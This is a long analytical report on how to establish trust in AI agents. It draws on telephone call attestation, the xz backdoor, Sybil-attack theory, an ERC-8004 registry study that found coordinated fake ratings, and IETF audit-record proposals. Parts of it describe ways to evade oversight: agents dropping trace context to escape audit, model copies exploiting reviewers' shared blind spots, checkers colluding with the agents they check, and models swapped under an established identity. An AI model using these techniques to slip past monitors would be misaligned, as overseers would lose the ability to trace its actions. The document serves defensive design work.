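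STI-GA, the body that can expel bad signers, is funded by signers' fees, which range from $450 to $97,500 a year, and its board consists of industry representatives. In 2025 it revoked the tokens of 99 companies that had not paid and another 99 that had not supplied the revenue data used to calculate their fees. The FCC says STI-GA has never permanently revoked a token for false attestation on its own initiative. STI-GA told the FCC that it had confronted some companies about improper signatures and they had corrected the problem. The FCC thinks STI-GA relies on an overly formal complaints process and may be too forgiving.

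Money only partly explains improper attestations. In its proposal, the FCC first names unclear rules as their primary cause, then shortly afterward calls dishonest telephone companies the main driver. About 45 of the spoofed level A calls that investigators traced in 2025 came from hacked calling platforms, so some signers were themselves victims. The largest carriers also earn money from callers, yet TNS found much less false signing among them. They probably have better controls and more to lose. They also deal with more of their callers directly, while a small wholesaler may know only the company that resells its service.

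### Faster tracing

Signatures can speed up investigations. Each company on a call's route knows only which company handed it the call, so investigators have to work backward one company at a time. In 2024 a trace took an average of 4.9 steps. A signature can give investigators the originating company's name immediately, even if the attestation level is false.

Bercu, who runs the Industry Traceback Group, which the telephone industry set up to trace calls, says that traces which once took months now take hours or days. STI-GA also credits signatures with making traces faster. But the Traceback Group has also automated many of its requests, and companies must now answer within 24 hours, so nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from signatures. In 2024, the group identified a signer in 70 percent of traces, and the signer was the originating company in 55 percent (Industry Traceback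 Group, 2025). In 336 traces, someone other than the originating company had signed the call at level A, which only the originating company may use.

Complaints to the FCC about spoofing also fell, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024. Bercu attributes the general decline in robocall complaints to signing, blocking, tracing and enforcement together. He also reports that losses from fraud rose by 25 to 30 percent in a year, as criminals moved from mass robocalls to live calls aimed at particular people. Robocalls remain common. YouMail, which sells protection against them, counted just over 4.25 billion in June 2026 (YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026)).

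### Would signers of agent records behave any better?

A company that hosts firm A's agent and issues its credentials would be in Lingo's position, since A pays it and could move to a less demanding host. The conflict is even more direct when A signs for its own agent. It is weaker for platform B, which has a reason to overlook minor misconduct or sign a favorable reference while A is a good customer. Once B has expelled the agent, it has no income from A to protect, so its complaint is less suspect, though B may still have other motives, such as harming a competitor.

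Platform C has more power than a person answering the phone. It can check which company issued the agent's credentials, refuse credentials from issuers with a poor record, or require the issuer to pay for losses caused by a false attestation. It will probably do so if it would bear the losses itself. If the agent mainly harms C's users or other companies' agents, C loses little and earns fees from the extra traffic, much like a telephone company that passes on suspicious calls.

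The FCC's proposed remedy for the Lingo case would work for only some statements about agents. Every valid telephone number has a company that assigned it and can confirm who may use it. Firm A can likewise confirm its agent's spending limit, but no company can say with the same authority whether the agent behaved well on B.

Faster tracing could carry over to AI agents more easily. If A has to sign whenever its agent opens an account, B knows whom to ask about the 4,000 malformed requests, even if everything else A signed about the agent was false. But telephone companies answer such questions within 24 hours because the FCC can cut them off if they don't, and B can't do that to A once the agent has moved on to C.

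## The xz backdoor and the limits of vouching among strangers

Lingo Telecom vouched for callers it had never dealt with. Volunteer software projects are usually more careful. A newcomer does useful work in public, and the people in charge grant more authority as that record grows. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan earned the trust of a project called xz this way, then used that trust to plant a backdoor.

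### Two years of useful work

xz is a widely used file-compression program for Linux. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after it as an unpaid hobby. Tan sent him a small, harmless patch on 29 October 2021 and followed it with others that still look fine in retrospect, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In April 2022 one Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A Dennis Ens soon joined in. When Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, Kumar asked why he was putting off a change of maintainer, and Ens suggested that he hand over part of the project.

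On 29 June Collin replied that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". The Intercept (2024) reported that by the end of the year Tan was changing the code directly and, as co-maintainer, needed nobody's approval. Tan first published a release in March 2023. The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data, so they probably belonged to invented people.

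In February 2024 Tan hid code in a new release. On several major Linux systems, the code let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in. Someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had supplied a change that the backdoor relied on, then asked Debian to adopt the latest version, and messages from more unknown addresses supported the request. Debian adopted it on 27 March. A week earlier, Collin had proposed listing Tan as a maintainer of the xz code inside the Linux kernel.

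Andres Freund found the backdoor the next day because remote logins on his test systems had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he shows a failed login that took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and says that he is not a security researcher. The backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. They might have spread much further if the attacker's code had run faster.

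Collin would not have foreseen the attack from a complete log of signed contributions. Nearly every entry before the attack would have been true, because Tan wrote the patches and they worked. Tan built up that record to gain trust and then exploit it. A check for false statements would have caught only the invented supporters.

The Linux Foundation's proposed personhood credentials would have made Kumar, Ens and Jansen harder to invent, but might have done little to stop Tan. LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was most likely behind the attack, and a state can employ a real person with a genuine credential.

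### How many people can one attacker pretend to be?

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that a system can do little about invented participants unless an authority confirms that each participant is distinct. *Distributed Computing Column 43* explains that older computer networks, such as those for airline reservations, rarely faced this problem because an administrator added each machine. In an open network, a participant has to test applicants itself or let those it has already accepted vouch for others.

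C could give each applicant a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest applicant could solve a hundred puzzles in that minute and pass as a hundred applicants. If C tests applicants at different times, an attacker with one ordinary computer can pass as any number of applicants by solving the puzzles one after another.

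Vouching makes matters worse. Suppose C accepts anyone whom three accepted participants vouch for. Once an attacker has three accepted identities, those identities can vouch for any number of others. The attacker may not need dishonest vouchers. If 30 honest participants test newcomers at different times, one weak computer can present one name to three of them, another name to the next three, and so on. It ends up with ten identities, each with three honest vouchers who tested it.

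To prevent this, participants would need nearly equal computing power, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and C would have to demand more vouchers than there are bad participants in the system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at scale. The alternative is an authority, though its role may not be obvious. Some systems that claimed to have no authority identified machines by their internet addresses, and so depended on whoever assigns them.

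### A ring of colluders in EigenTrust

Another defense is to accept everybody but give more weight to ratings from participants with good reputations. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed such a system for file-sharing networks, where some users offered corrupted files. It calculates reputations as follows:

```
s(i,j) = i's satisfactory downloads from j, minus the unsatisfactory ones
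c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / sum of max(s(i,m), 0) over all m
t(j)   = (1 − a) × [sum of c(i,j) × t(i) over all i] + a × p(j)
```

The second line gives every rater one unit of trust to divide, so nobody gains influence by giving enormous ratings. In the third line, t(j) is j's reputation, and p(j) is j's share of another unit, which is divided among a few participants whom the designers trust from the start. The parameter a determines how much p(j) counts.

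The formula describes a walker who moves from one participant to another. At each step, the walker returns to a pre-trusted participant with probability a, and otherwise follows one of the current participant's ratings. A participant's reputation is the share of time the walker spends there.

Suppose Petra is the only pre-trusted participant and a is 0.2. She has had equally good experiences with Henry and Max, who both give all their trust to her. Nobody has rated Nina or Otto. Max then forms a ring with them, in which he rates only Nina, Nina rates only Otto, and Otto rates only Max.

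| Participant | Reputation before the ring | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|
| Petra | 0.556 | 0.294 |
| Henry | 0.222 | 0.118 |
| Max | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Nina | 0 | 0.193 |
| Otto | 0 | 0.154 |

Max's new reputation, for example, is 0.8 × (½ × 0.294 + 0.154) = 0.241. The ring's share rises from 22 to 59 percent without any new ratings from outside, and even Otto now ranks above Henry. A walker who enters the ring circles it until the next return to Petra. The pre-trusted participants do limit the damage, because if *a* were zero, the walker would never leave and the ring would end up with all the reputation.

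Kamvar and colleagues reported that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations, even when 70 percent of participants colluded. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) called their evaluation flawed and found that an attacker with 50 Sybil identities could more than double its reputation. The first result measures bad downloads and the second measures reputation, and colluders can gain reputation while most users still download good files. Traupman's result is still a concern for any market that lets sellers do more as their reputation rises.

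Traupman also tested an attack that resembles the xz case. The attacker passes reputation to Sybil identities, cheats people under those names and discards each one when complaints arrive, while the main identity receives no complaints. Sybil identities created by a pre-trusted participant started with nine times the reputation of those created by anyone else.

The formula also ignores any excess of complaints over good dealings. If B has had 100 good dealings with A's agent and then receives 4,000 malformed requests from it, the difference is −3,900, which the formula replaces with zero, the same rating B would give if the two had never met.

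### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can fully resist Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are.

The proof starts with a symmetric function that ranks Henry above Max. Max creates a false copy of every participant, including himself, and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves, so the function must give the false Henry the same score as the real one. Max therefore controls an identity that scores as high as Henry, who ranked above him. The same argument applies to any symmetric function that ever ranks one participant above another.

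Max may not need to copy everyone. Loiseau's (2016) lecture notes in *Network Economics* give a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if an attacker can add only one identity.

Copying the network fails against EigenTrust because a false Petra would not be on the designers' list of pre-trusted participants. The ring still works, because a walker who enters it once can visit Max several times, and each visit counts.

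### Limiting trust by flow

A better method counts each unit of trust once. C chooses itself, or someone it trusts, as the starting point and treats every endorsement as a pipe with limited capacity. C's trust in a stranger is the largest amount of trust that can flow through the pipes from the starting point to the stranger.

Suppose C trusts Dora and Emil for $50 each. Both are honest, but Mallory has fooled each of them into trusting her for $10. She has a thousand false identities behind her.

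```
     ┌── $50 ──> Dora ── $10 ──┐
C ───┤                         ├──> Mallory ──> 1,000 false identities
     └── $50 ──> Emil ── $10 ──┘
```

At most $20 can flow from C to Mallory's group, because all of it has to pass through the two $10 links. This limit holds even if her identities trust one another for millions of dollars or she invents another million identities. A system that simply counted endorsements would credit each of her thousand identities with 999 endorsements from the others.

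However, C has to keep a running total. If it judged each false identity separately, each could receive the full $20, and C might risk $20,000.

Advogato, a website for free-software developers that began in 1999, used network flow from a few trusted accounts to decide whom to accept as members. A few years later, Haifeng Yu and colleagues applied a related idea to networks of friends in SybilGuard and SybilLimit. Software follows random chains of friendships from each participant, and one participant accepts another if their chains meet. If attackers have befriended few honest people, few chains lead into the attackers' part of the network. The number of false identities that honest participants accept then depends on the number of those friendships, however many identities the attackers create.

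According to Loiseau, false identities cannot increase an attacker's own flow, but they can still improve the attacker's rank. An attacker can overtake a rival by cutting off the trust that reaches the rival through the attacker.

This protection puts newcomers at a disadvantage. If nobody connected to C has dealt with a new company, C's trust in it is zero, the same as for a fabricated one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, suggest that new agents could put down larger deposits, start with restricted tasks or complete demonstrations, but they don't know which balance would work best. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture without proof that a reputation system cannot be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once, which would make some such tradeoff unavoidable.

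Flow also depends on honest people rarely vouching for attackers, or at least not trusting them with much. In the xz case, a calculation starting from Collin would have given Kumar and Ens no weight, since nobody he knew had vouched for them, but it would also have given none to a genuine user with a complaint and no such connection. It would not have stopped Tan, whom Collin trusted directly and eventually with the whole project. Collin couldn't have limited his trust in Tan to $10, because a single bad release was enough for the attack.

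### AgentValve: a limit on payments between agents

Money is easier to divide. In October 2026 Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, applied the flow limit to agents that buy services from one another in markets anyone can join. They were responding partly to measurements of ERC-8004, a public agent registry in which false ratings turned out to be cheap and common. Their system runs on a blockchain and works like this:

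1. At the start, a few trusted accounts extend limited amounts of trust to selected agents.
2. A new seller can buy its first trust with a fee that it never gets back. A $10 fee buys $10 of trust, so splitting the money among a thousand false sellers gains nothing.
3. A buyer who wants to pay $5 looks for chains of trust to the seller that can carry $5. The program on the blockchain checks them, transfers the money and reserves the trust on every link, so that no other payment can use it.
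4. If the buyer reports a good result, the program frees the reserved trust and adds $5 of direct trust from the buyer to the seller. After a bad report, it permanently removes the reserved trust from every link. If the buyer misses the deadline, it frees the trust and adds none.

The rule for bad reports penalizes careless vouching, because an agent that trusted a bad seller can support fewer payments afterward. But a malicious buyer can exploit the rule by paying honest sellers and then complaining falsely, which uses up the trust between honest agents. Limiting the length of chains reduces the damage. If a chain may have at most six links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most five dollars of trust.

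Zhang and colleagues tested the Sybil protection on artificial networks and on one built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, adding as many as 10,000 false identities. The amount honest buyers could lose at one time never exceeded the trust leading into the attackers' region. Two simpler policies, which counted good ratings or added up the payments raters reported, would have multiplied the possible loss by 10,000. The result follows from the system's mathematical proof, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed and is weaker evidence of what real attackers would try.

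Another test measured how much honest trade the limit prevents. The researchers tried 100 payments, none larger than about $12, on the Ethereum network, which had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. Every buyer had some chain of links to the seller, but for 44 payments no combination of routes could carry the full amount. The program's limits on the length and number of chains blocked other payments, and only 50 succeeded even when those limits were generous. In an artificial network of 8,192 participants with six outgoing links each, all 100 succeeded. An established market may come to resemble the artificial network, but agents would have to build the connections first.

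Fees would be tolerable for all but the smallest purchases. A payment over a single direct link cost between 4 and 21 cents, and 87 percent of transfers in the Ethereum data were between parties that had dealt with each other before.

The system limits how much buyers can lose at one time but not their total losses over the years. A seller can also raise the limit by behaving well before it commits fraud. If it completes a hundred $10 jobs for a satisfied buyer, it earns $1,000 of direct trust, which it can use to make one fraudulent $1,000 sale. This is Tan's strategy applied to sales, and it is profitable if the honest jobs cost little to do. The seller can refund the payments for the honest jobs without losing the trust they created. If a buyer notices a fraud only after the deadline, the seller keeps its trust and can repeat the fraud.

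Much of the harm that agents do involves no purchase. Suppose A's agent pays B for an account and then sends the 4,000 malformed requests. B received the payment, so a bad report from B can reduce only B's trust in A. C's trust in A would change only if its chain of trust to A ran through B.

### When the vouchers are copies of one model

The xz attacker spent more than two years building one trusted identity and a few crude personas to support it. An operator with a capable AI model could start hundreds of agents on the same day, each with its own name, style and projects. The agents could all do real work and review one another's contributions. The operator could then sacrifice their reputations one at a time with little loss.

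Honest vouchers can also make the same mistakes, a weakness that PGP's rule about three marginal introducers already had. Suppose three reviewers each miss a backdoor 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If they are copies of one model, and half of each copy's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss it in about 5 percent of cases, fifty times as often. An attacker with the same model can search for the blind spot in private before submitting anything.

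Sybil defenses don't detect this problem. The three copies may belong to unrelated companies whose endorsements are all sincere. C could count vouchers that use the same model as one, but it would need to know which model each uses, and different models may still share weaknesses.

A good record may also describe an agent that no longer exists, because an operator can replace the model, change the instructions or connect new tools while keeping the same name and signing key. Erasing the record after every change would make honest operators lose their history whenever they fixed a bug, but if the record always survived, an operator could build a reputation with a careful agent and then install a reckless one under the same name.

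Chishti and colleagues propose giving older evidence less weight and keeping separate records for different kinds of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, measured by automated tests. Another has completed only 30 security audits, with an 85 percent success rate, but human experts checked them. The second agent is chosen to audit a financial program that holds $10 million. Chishti and colleagues also warn that agents and the parties who check them can collude, and recommend assigning checkers at random. If all the available checkers run the same model, random assignment won't make their mistakes independent.

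Separate records would have shown that Tan was good at writing patches and had no history of controlling releases. But nobody can build a history of using that control responsibly before receiving it. With an agent, the operator can at least let C test the exact version in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. C would still have to make sure the version it tested is the one that gets access.

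## ERC-8004: a public reputation registry for agents, measured

C could test A's agent itself, but it might first want to know what others have said about the agent. Since January 2026, public registries based on the ERC-8004 standard have let anyone register an AI agent and almost anyone rate it. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard, and the registries now run on more than twenty blockchains, including Ethereum. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single company can delete an entry.

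### What the registries hold

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that represents ownership. The token can point to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it. Owners can add this file later or not at all. They can also sell the token, and Singh warns that the agent's reputation goes with it. RNWY's *Agent8*, a profile on a site that scores agents, lists about 1,200 reviews and six changes of ownership for one agent.

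The reputation registry holds the ratings. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), each entry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's blockchain address, a value, up to two tags that indicate what the value measures, and an optional link to a file with details. In an example from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a reviewer records an uptime of 99.77 percent as 9977 with two decimal places and the tag "uptime".

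Many entries contain much less. One from the day after the launch, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives agent 14645 a score of 80 with no tags and the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." Nothing in it indicates that the reviewer had ever used the agent.

A reviewer can revoke an entry. The registry then marks it as revoked and excludes it from averages, but the entry stays readable. Anyone can attach a response, for example to show that a customer received a refund. If B had accused the wrong agent and revoked the complaint, C would see the revocation attached to it.

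The registry lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorized operators. This rule applies to addresses rather than people, so an owner can send a little money to a new address and post a rating from there.

The original proposal, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), let a client leave feedback only if the agent had authorized it when accepting the client's task. Contributors to the proposal's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, objected that this did not stop Sybil identities and only discouraged feedback, and the deployed version dropped the requirement. B could not have complained under the old rule, because A's agent was B's customer. It had never accepted a task from B and had no reason to authorize a rating. B can now post its complaint, but anyone can also post a false one.

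The validation registry is meant for independent checks. An agent's owner would ask a named validator to examine a piece of work, perhaps by repeating it, and the validator would return a score from 0 to 100. This registry is not yet part of the official deployment. In September 2026 Singh reported that it was being reworked and that the standard was still a draft. When 0G Labs (2026) announced that its blockchain had joined the official deployment in June, it listed only the identity and reputation registries.

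### Registered agents and working agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from ERC-8004's launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback entries.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
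| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The percentages in the second row amount to roughly 12,000 agents. Some of these may not have worked, because the researchers counted every service that a file declared, whether or not anything answered at the address. But they accepted a file as valid only if one line matched the standard's identifier exactly. A quarter of the agents on Base had files that failed this test, and some of those agents may have worked.

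Many of the rest were placeholders. More than half the agents on Ethereum and over a third on Base had no link to a file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had files, but 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain, used the same stock description of a trading agent. Bulk registration can be innocent. For instance, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

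OB-David separately counted agents on Ethereum in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that about 95 percent had no client feedback by 9 June, which agrees with Xiong and colleagues' figures. Agents rarely rated other agents. One reader pointed out in the discussion of the study that agents may work together and assess each other without recording any of it on a blockchain, so a sparse registry does not prove that agents have few dealings.

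### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings cannot move the average wherever their authors like.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

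They conclude that the registry meets none of them.

The standard lets entries use different scales, which makes them hard to combine. Suppose an agent has a quality rating of 87 out of 100, a response time of 560 milliseconds, and a 1 to show that its address can be reached. The average of these entries, 216, is meaningless. A user can ask for one tag at a time, but the standard does not fix a scale for each tag. On Ethereum, 19 entries tagged "review" had a median of 4, and the middle half ranged from 4 to 86. Some reviewers had evidently scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

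The registry also accepts almost any number, up to 38 digits long. For an agent with *n* ratings that average *m*, a single new rating *x* can therefore produce any average *τ*:

```
x = (n + 1) × τ − n × m
```

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. A website that displays scores can easily prevent this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker then has to post several ratings at the maximum, v_max. The number needed is

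```
k = n × (τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up
```

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, since the formula gives 4 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 4. Posting a rating on Base costs a median of $0.0027 in network fees, so the owner would pay about one cent. If the agent had 400 ratings with the same average, it would need 400 more, which would cost $1.08, but few agents have 400 ratings. The median agent needs only one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents need five or fewer, depending on the blockchain.

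Reviewers can attach a payment reference or name the task the agent performed as evidence of a real interaction, but at least 98.7 percent of entries on each blockchain have neither. This evidence is optional, so its absence does not prove that no interaction happened. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid for anything with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual requests, usually in USDC, a digital dollar. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers had made any transfer of the kind x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the feedback.

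Xiong and colleagues describe those figures as upper limits on the share of feedback backed by a payment. That holds for x402 payments from the reviewer's own address. A genuine customer who paid another way, paid from a second address, or used a free service would still fail the test.

To compare costs with gains, the researchers used the payments an agent had received as a measure of what was at stake. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. This is limited evidence that false ratings are profitable, because an agent's past income is not the profit from a false rating, and the study does not show that any customer chose an agent because of its score. The small sums may also mean that few people have had much reason to cheat so far. But a false rating costs so little that even a small benefit would exceed the cost.

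### Who wrote the feedback?

A new blockchain address needs some money before it can post anything, so Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first sent money to each reviewer's address. They put two reviewers in the same group if they had the same first funder or if one had funded the other. They also combined groups on different blockchains when the same address had funded them. They flagged the grouped reviewers as coordinated, then recalculated each agent's reputation without them.

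| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the groups behave very much like one person running a script. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Almost three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70, and the group posted 6,295 entries in its busiest 24 hours. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the addresses then became inactive.

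A shared first funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals to many customers from one account, so two strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange can end up in the same group. A platform that gives its users starting money would have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were programs on the blockchain, which removes some of these cases, but they don't describe a filter for exchanges' ordinary accounts. The exclusion also makes the test miss real coordination. The 80 addresses on Base received their money through such a program, and the researchers had to trace the operator separately.

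The ratings with payment references are hard to interpret. On Base, 92.6 percent of them came from flagged reviewers, the same proportion as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that payment references don't indicate whether feedback is genuine, because the registry does not check them. But they found that 669 of the 770 payment references contained a code that led to an actual payment, and all but one of those payments had gone through the same marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. At least 612 of these 669 ratings must have come from flagged reviewers. Colluders may have paid each other through the marketplace or copied other people's codes. The reviewers may equally have been real customers whose addresses were funded by the marketplace or by an exchange popular with its users.

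The motive is often unclear too. On Ethereum, the data suggest that the flagged ratings were meant to raise scores, as bought praise would be. Among agents there with a valid registration file, a declared service and some unflagged feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, however, removing them typically raised scores. On Base, 11,618 of the agents with flagged feedback had no link to a registration file, so customers could not have learned from the registry what those agents did, and nobody would gain much by praising them. Automated scoring services or test programs working through the whole list could explain that feedback at least as well as fraud.

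The group of 20 reviewers wrote about three quarters of all feedback on BNB Smart Chain, so most of the feedback there would be suspect even if every other flagged reviewer were innocent. But that group rated only 312 agents. The finding that 3,356 agents there would have no feedback left depends largely on the other groups, which Xiong and colleagues describe in less detail. Most of these ratings would be of little use to C whether they came from fraudsters or harmless scripts, since either may have rated agents they never dealt with.

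### The designers' answer

The designers never promised a reliable score. In an earlier version of the specification, they acknowledged that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents. They described the protocol's contribution as publishing feedback in a common format, and expected others to build reputation systems on top, for example by rating the reviewers. RNWY reports that Marco De Rossi, a co-author, defended the design by saying that everyone gets the same data. Singh adds that participants in the early discussion feared a single official score would encourage monopolies and gaming.

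CryptoSlate, a trade publication, noted that the designers also warned in the specification that averages over unfiltered reviewers, the calculation Xiong and colleagues attacked, are open to Sybil attacks, and that the registry calculates an average only after the user supplies a list of reviewers to include. A careless user can defeat this precaution by requesting the list of everyone who has rated the agent and submitting it unchanged.

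Xiong and colleagues reply that the reputation systems the designers expected do not exist yet, and that any such system would start from the same unreliable entries. The first claim is a little too strong, since they mention Helixa, a service that calculates its own scores for agents on Base. But a better formula cannot recover information that reviewers never supplied. It can discard ratings that have no evidence behind them, but most agents would then have no ratings left.

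Certificate Transparency divides the labor in the same way, but it has a closed list of authorities, and domain owners look for false entries. The reputation registry is open to everyone, and often nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to dispute a false rating. An agent's owner will not report false praise, and a customer cannot know whether a stranger's purchase took place.

C could still use the registry as the designers intended if it already knew some of the reviewers, such as B and a few other platforms, and which addresses belonged to them. It could then read only their entries and ignore nearly all of the 155,300 in the registry. The registry would serve as a shared notice board for organizations that trust each other for other reasons, which is useful but does not help C with an agent that only strangers have rated. A clean record on one blockchain would not be enough to establish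 that an agent is reliable either. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found no significant correlation between their scores on the two chains.

### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's designers and took their comments into account. They recommend six changes, none of which they have built or tested:

1. **Separate reserved identities from live agents.** The standard would define one test of whether an agent is live, and search tools would hide agents that fail it. This would clear away most placeholders, although a dishonest owner can also run a working service.

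2. **Define what each tag measures.** Every tag would have a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that software knows a high response time is bad. There would also be one standard tag for an overall rating. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, because it requires agreement on definitions and no judgment about who is honest.

3. **Use a more robust average.** The registry would calculate a median or drop the most extreme ratings, and would limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median protects an agent with hundreds of honest ratings, but if it has only four, five false ratings from five new addresses are enough to control the result. On Base they would cost less than two cents.

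4. **Tie feedback to an interaction.** Each rating would have to refer to a payment or task that others can check. If the designers consider that too strict, the registry could at least count ratings with and without evidence separately. Colluders could get around a payment requirement by paying each other and sending the money back.

5. **Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise.** A reviewer might put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute shows that the rating was false, or ratings might count in proportion to the payments behind them. Deposits need somebody to decide the disputes. They would also make B risk its own money to warn others about A.

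6. **Limit influence per person instead of per address.** The registry would group reviewers by shared funding or by a verified identity and cap each group's influence. It would also bar an owner's whole group from rating the owner's agent.

A small scoring project called Trust Agent already does something close to the last of these. It gives all reviewers with the same first funder a single vote, so 200 addresses with one source of money count once. The project claims only that "cheap wallet-spam stops working", not that this proves honesty. An attacker can still use several sources of money, and honest customers of the same exchange have to share a vote.

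Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence and suggest checking that the reviewer had paid the rated agent. That suits a market where customers review sellers, but A's agent was B's customer, so any money went from A to B. B would fail the check and could not report the 4,000 malformed requests. Accepting payments in either direction would let B's complaint through, but would still exclude a company whose agents received the hidden instructions if it had never traded with A.

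## Signed records of agent actions: the IETF proposals and receipts from the other side

Few reviewers on the ERC-8004 registries attach evidence that they dealt with the agent they rate. Engineers at the IETF are discussing ways to create such evidence while an agent works. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that everyone involved in a task record their own part of it. An auditor can later combine these records without having to trust the agent.

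### Who records what

In this design, the user's software records requests and approvals. The agent records its actions and any work it hands to other agents. Each service records the request as it arrived, whatever the agent says it sent, and what the service did in response. The design has four types of record:

- An interaction record holds a conversation, including prompts, answers, approvals and refusals.
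- An action record describes one call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect.
- A delegation record states who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits.
- An authorization transition record notes a change in what the agent may do, such as a new approval or an expired permission.

The last type lets an auditor work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. For example, if a company halves its purchasing agent's spending limit during a negotiation, the records show which limit applied when the agent closed the deal.

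A shared context, which travels with each request, links the records. In simplified form, one record might look like this:

```
trace:         trip-71
event:         request-2
follows:       request-1
actor:         the user's agent
on behalf of:  the user
content:       economy fare, at most $300
```

An auditor collects every record with the trace "trip-71" and uses the "follows" line to put them in order. This requires no central system to match the records, but every participant has to pass the context on. A dishonest agent could drop the context or start a new trace halfway through. Platform B would then have a record of the 4,000 malformed requests, but the record would not link them to anyone's instruction.

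B could refuse requests that arrive without a context, but that would also turn away many honest agents. Sweeney (2026) responded to the proposal by asking for guidance on chains where one step uses cookies or API keys instead of the standard authorization system. Such chains are probably common, since Otsuka and colleagues report that almost half of organizations run agents on shared API keys.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe two protections for records. Attestation provides evidence about the machine and software that produced a record, and transparency logging establishes that the record existed with particular content at a certain time. An auditing system may use either, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence has to be, though they expect important records to have both. They want a separate auditing service to store and sign the records. An agent may store its own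 records, but then the auditor has to trust the agent's operator more.

### The cheap flight that became a business-class ticket

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be canceled. The user wants a refund but does not know which agent made the mistake.

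An auditor can compare each request with the one before it. Suppose the user set a limit of $300 and the ticket cost $1,900:

| User's agent asked the agency for | Agency's agent asked the airline for | Airline's agent issued | Who erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fare up to $2,000 | Any fare up to $2,000 | Business class, $1,900 | User's agent |
| Economy, up to $300 | Business class, up to $2,000 | Business class, $1,900 | Agency's agent |
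| Economy, up to $300 | Economy, up to $300 | Business class, $1,900 | Airline's agent |

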